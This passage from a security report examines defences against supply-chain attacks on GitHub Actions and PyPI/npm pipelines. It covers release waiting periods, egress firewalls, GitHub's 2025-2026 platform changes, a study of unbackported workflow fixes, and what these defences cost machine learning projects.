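Requiring a maintainer to approve workflow runs would have stopped the PyTorch researchers only if the maintainer had noticed the altered workflow. In the tj-actions incident, nobody would have had a reason to refuse approval, because trusted workflows called the compromised action during ordinary runs.

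### Waiting periods

The malicious PyPI releases of Ultralytics, LiteLLM and elementary-data were each available for less than thirteen hours, so waiting one day before installing new releases would have protected people who installed these packages from PyPI. It would also have kept Trivy 0.69.4 out of LiteLLM's pipeline. torchtriton was available for about five days, so a three-day wait would have protected only people who installed it in the first three days.

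These figures overstate the benefit of short waits because they only cover discovered attacks. Malware that nobody notices for a month would outlast any of these waits. Waiting also doesn't protect projects that use movable tags. The tj-actions attackers changed the code behind versions that projects had used for months, and users of the "latest" container images of elementary-data and LiteLLM received malicious images immediately.

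GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before it proposes a routine version update. InfoQ reports that programmers disagree about such delays. One commenter called them the "lowest tech solution" imaginable from a company with GitHub's ability to analyse code. Another replied that a delay works without up-to-date detection rules and gives scanners time to examine a release. The second argument is stronger, but a delay helps only if someone finds the malicious code during the wait. Users discovered three of the four malicious releases on PyPI from Ultralytics, LiteLLM and elementary-data, and a security company discovered the fourth. If most users wait, scanners will have to find more of these attacks.

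### Limits on outgoing connections

A pipeline usually needs to contact only a few known servers. GitHub is building a firewall for its own runners. It works outside the virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the machine cannot turn it off. Projects would first record their normal traffic and then block everything else. According to InfoQ, the firewall was in technical preview by July 2026 and only recorded connections.

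An enforced list of permitted network destinations would have stopped GhostAction's workflows from sending secrets to the attackers' server, and would probably have stopped Trivy from sending out LiteLLM's PyPI token. It is weaker when the data can leave through a permitted service. The tj-actions attackers printed secrets in GitHub's logs, although Chaiwut and Nikiforakis note that unusual web requests from the action alerted researchers. Moazen and colleagues describe malicious npm packages in 2026 that used the job token to save stolen secrets in the victim's own repository.

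Machine learning pipelines are harder to restrict because they download models, datasets and GPU software from many places, some of which also accept uploads. GitHub's firewall does not cover self-hosted runners, including a project's own GPU machines.

### What GitHub has changed

GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that the privileged trigger would always use the workflow on the default branch, which closed the Nx attackers' route through old branches. GitHub also closed a gap in the rules that limit an environment's secrets to certain branches. It had checked these rules against the name of the contributor's branch, which the contributor chooses, and now checks them against the branch or trial merge that runs.

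*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) reviews the further changes that GitHub made in 2026, up to July.

| Change | In force | Fault it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged trigger uses only the default branch | 8 December 2025 | Old faulty workflow, as at Nx | Faults on the default branch |
| Checkout action refuses forks' code under the privileged trigger | 18 June 2026, in version 7 | Running a stranger's code with secrets, as at Trivy | Code fetched in other ways; workflows started by comments |
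| Read-only cache for untrusted triggers | 26 June 2026 | Cache poisoning, as at Ultralytics | Workflows that opt out |
| Rules on who and what may start a workflow | Preview from 18 June 2026, since made generally available | Unwanted starts, as at elementary-data | Repositories whose administrators set no suitable rule |
| Hold on suspicious runs | 28 July 2026 | Workflows added with stolen accounts, as in GhostAction | Private repositories; runs that GitHub does not recognise |
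| npm makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | By July 2026 | Quick publication from a hijacked account | Owners who do not notice in time |
| npm version 12 does not run installation scripts by default | By July 2026 | Malware that runs during installation | Malware that runs when a program uses the package |

None of the automatic changes would have stopped the elementary-data attack, which started with a comment and inserted text into a command. The default block on pull_request_target that GitHub scheduled for 2 December 2026 doesn't cover comments either. To stop the attack, the maintainers would have had to set a rule themselves. InfoQ observes that the automatic changes are moderate and that the strongest protections remain optional.

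The npm changes do not protect Python users. A similar ban on installation scripts would not have stopped LiteLLM's malware, which ran when Python started.

### Fixes that do not reach older releases

Many projects maintain several versions at once, each on its own release branch with its own copy of the workflow files. A maintainer who fixes a workflow on the main branch has to copy the fix to the other branches, which is called backporting. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured how often maintainers do this.

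They ran the scanner zizmor on workflow files before and after 1,903,191 changes. A change counted as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and added none. This produced 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects. In June 2026 they checked whether the same weaknesses remained on the projects' release branches, which they recognised by name:

| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
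| Still has the weakness | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| No longer has it, or never did | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| Does not contain the workflow | 171,191 | 36.1% |
| Total | 474,490 | 100% |

Of the branches that contain the workflow, 74.0% were still vulnerable, but only 29.6% of projects had at least one vulnerable branch. Those projects had 31 vulnerable branches on average, and one had 2,971.

Few maintainers backport fixes deliberately. Of the 78,907 branches without the weakness, 41,408 lost it on the same day as the main branch, probably through an automatic merge. Only 19,476 received what looks like a separate, later fix, with a median delay of 243 days. One project, azle, accounted for 5,581 of these.

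Maintainers carried over fixes for dangerous triggers more often than fixes for the other three problems. Dangerous triggers remained on 33.0% of the relevant branches, compared with 66.4% for script injection, 81.7% for excessive permissions and 91.6% for unpinned actions.

A vulnerable workflow on an old branch does harm only if something runs it. Since December 2025, outsiders can no longer run one through the privileged trigger, so many of these branches are less dangerous than the percentages suggest. But some are still maintained. In a sample of 600 release branches, 53.7% of the vulnerable ones had received a commit in the previous two years. When maintainers publish a fix for an old version, the old workflow may call unpinned actions while it has access to publishing credentials.

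Copying a fix to another branch is often difficult because the branches have diverged. In 60.5% of the vulnerable branches, the part of the file that the maintainer had changed was no longer in the same place. Ma and colleagues built a tool, WorkflowBP, that finds jobs and steps by their content and uses a language model to help with the hardest cases. Its fixes passed automatic checks for 67.9% of 12,000 files, compared with 18.0% for copying the change directly. The researchers ran only 17 of the repaired workflows, all successfully.

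They also sent 176 proposed fixes to maintainers, who confirmed 44. Of the 16 cases resolved so far, maintainers merged two fixes and removed the affected branches in the other 14. Maintainers declined 34 proposals because they had no plans to maintain the branches. For many projects, deleting old branches would take less work than repairing them.

Ma and colleagues sampled public projects in general and do not report machine learning projects separately. The finding could still matter to libraries that support several release lines because their users cannot upgrade quickly, for example when a new version needs a different CUDA version. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October partly to deliver fixes for older versions. Libraries that still publish from several branches should check the workflows on each one.

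### What the defences cost a machine learning project

Read-only tokens and separate publishing credentials would together have stopped or limited six of the eight attacks, and they use no GPU time. Maintainers have to work out which jobs need write access, but they seldom have to repeat that work. A project with little time should start with these two defences.

Ephemeral GPU machines cost more than reused ones, but a project can limit the expense by using them only for outsiders' code and jobs with valuable credentials. Release builds also take longer without a shared cache. If each of forty wheels takes two hours to compile, a release needs 80 machine-hours. That is reasonable once a month but a heavy burden for nightly builds, which could keep their own cache that no test job can write to.

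Fast releases conflict with approvals and waiting periods. Users of a library like LiteLLM may want a new version on the day a new language model appears, and nightly builds lose much of their purpose if people wait three days to install them. People who want the newest version immediately could install it on a machine without important credentials and update their production systems later.

In projects with many outside contributors, maintainers' attention is often the scarcest resource. GitHub's new rules let a project give someone write access without letting them start workflows. PyTorch gives regular contributors write access largely so that their tests can start without approval, so blocking them from starting any workflows would bring back the approval delays. PyTorch could instead let them start ordinary tests but reserve manually started workflows, which often handle releases, for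 a few maintainers.
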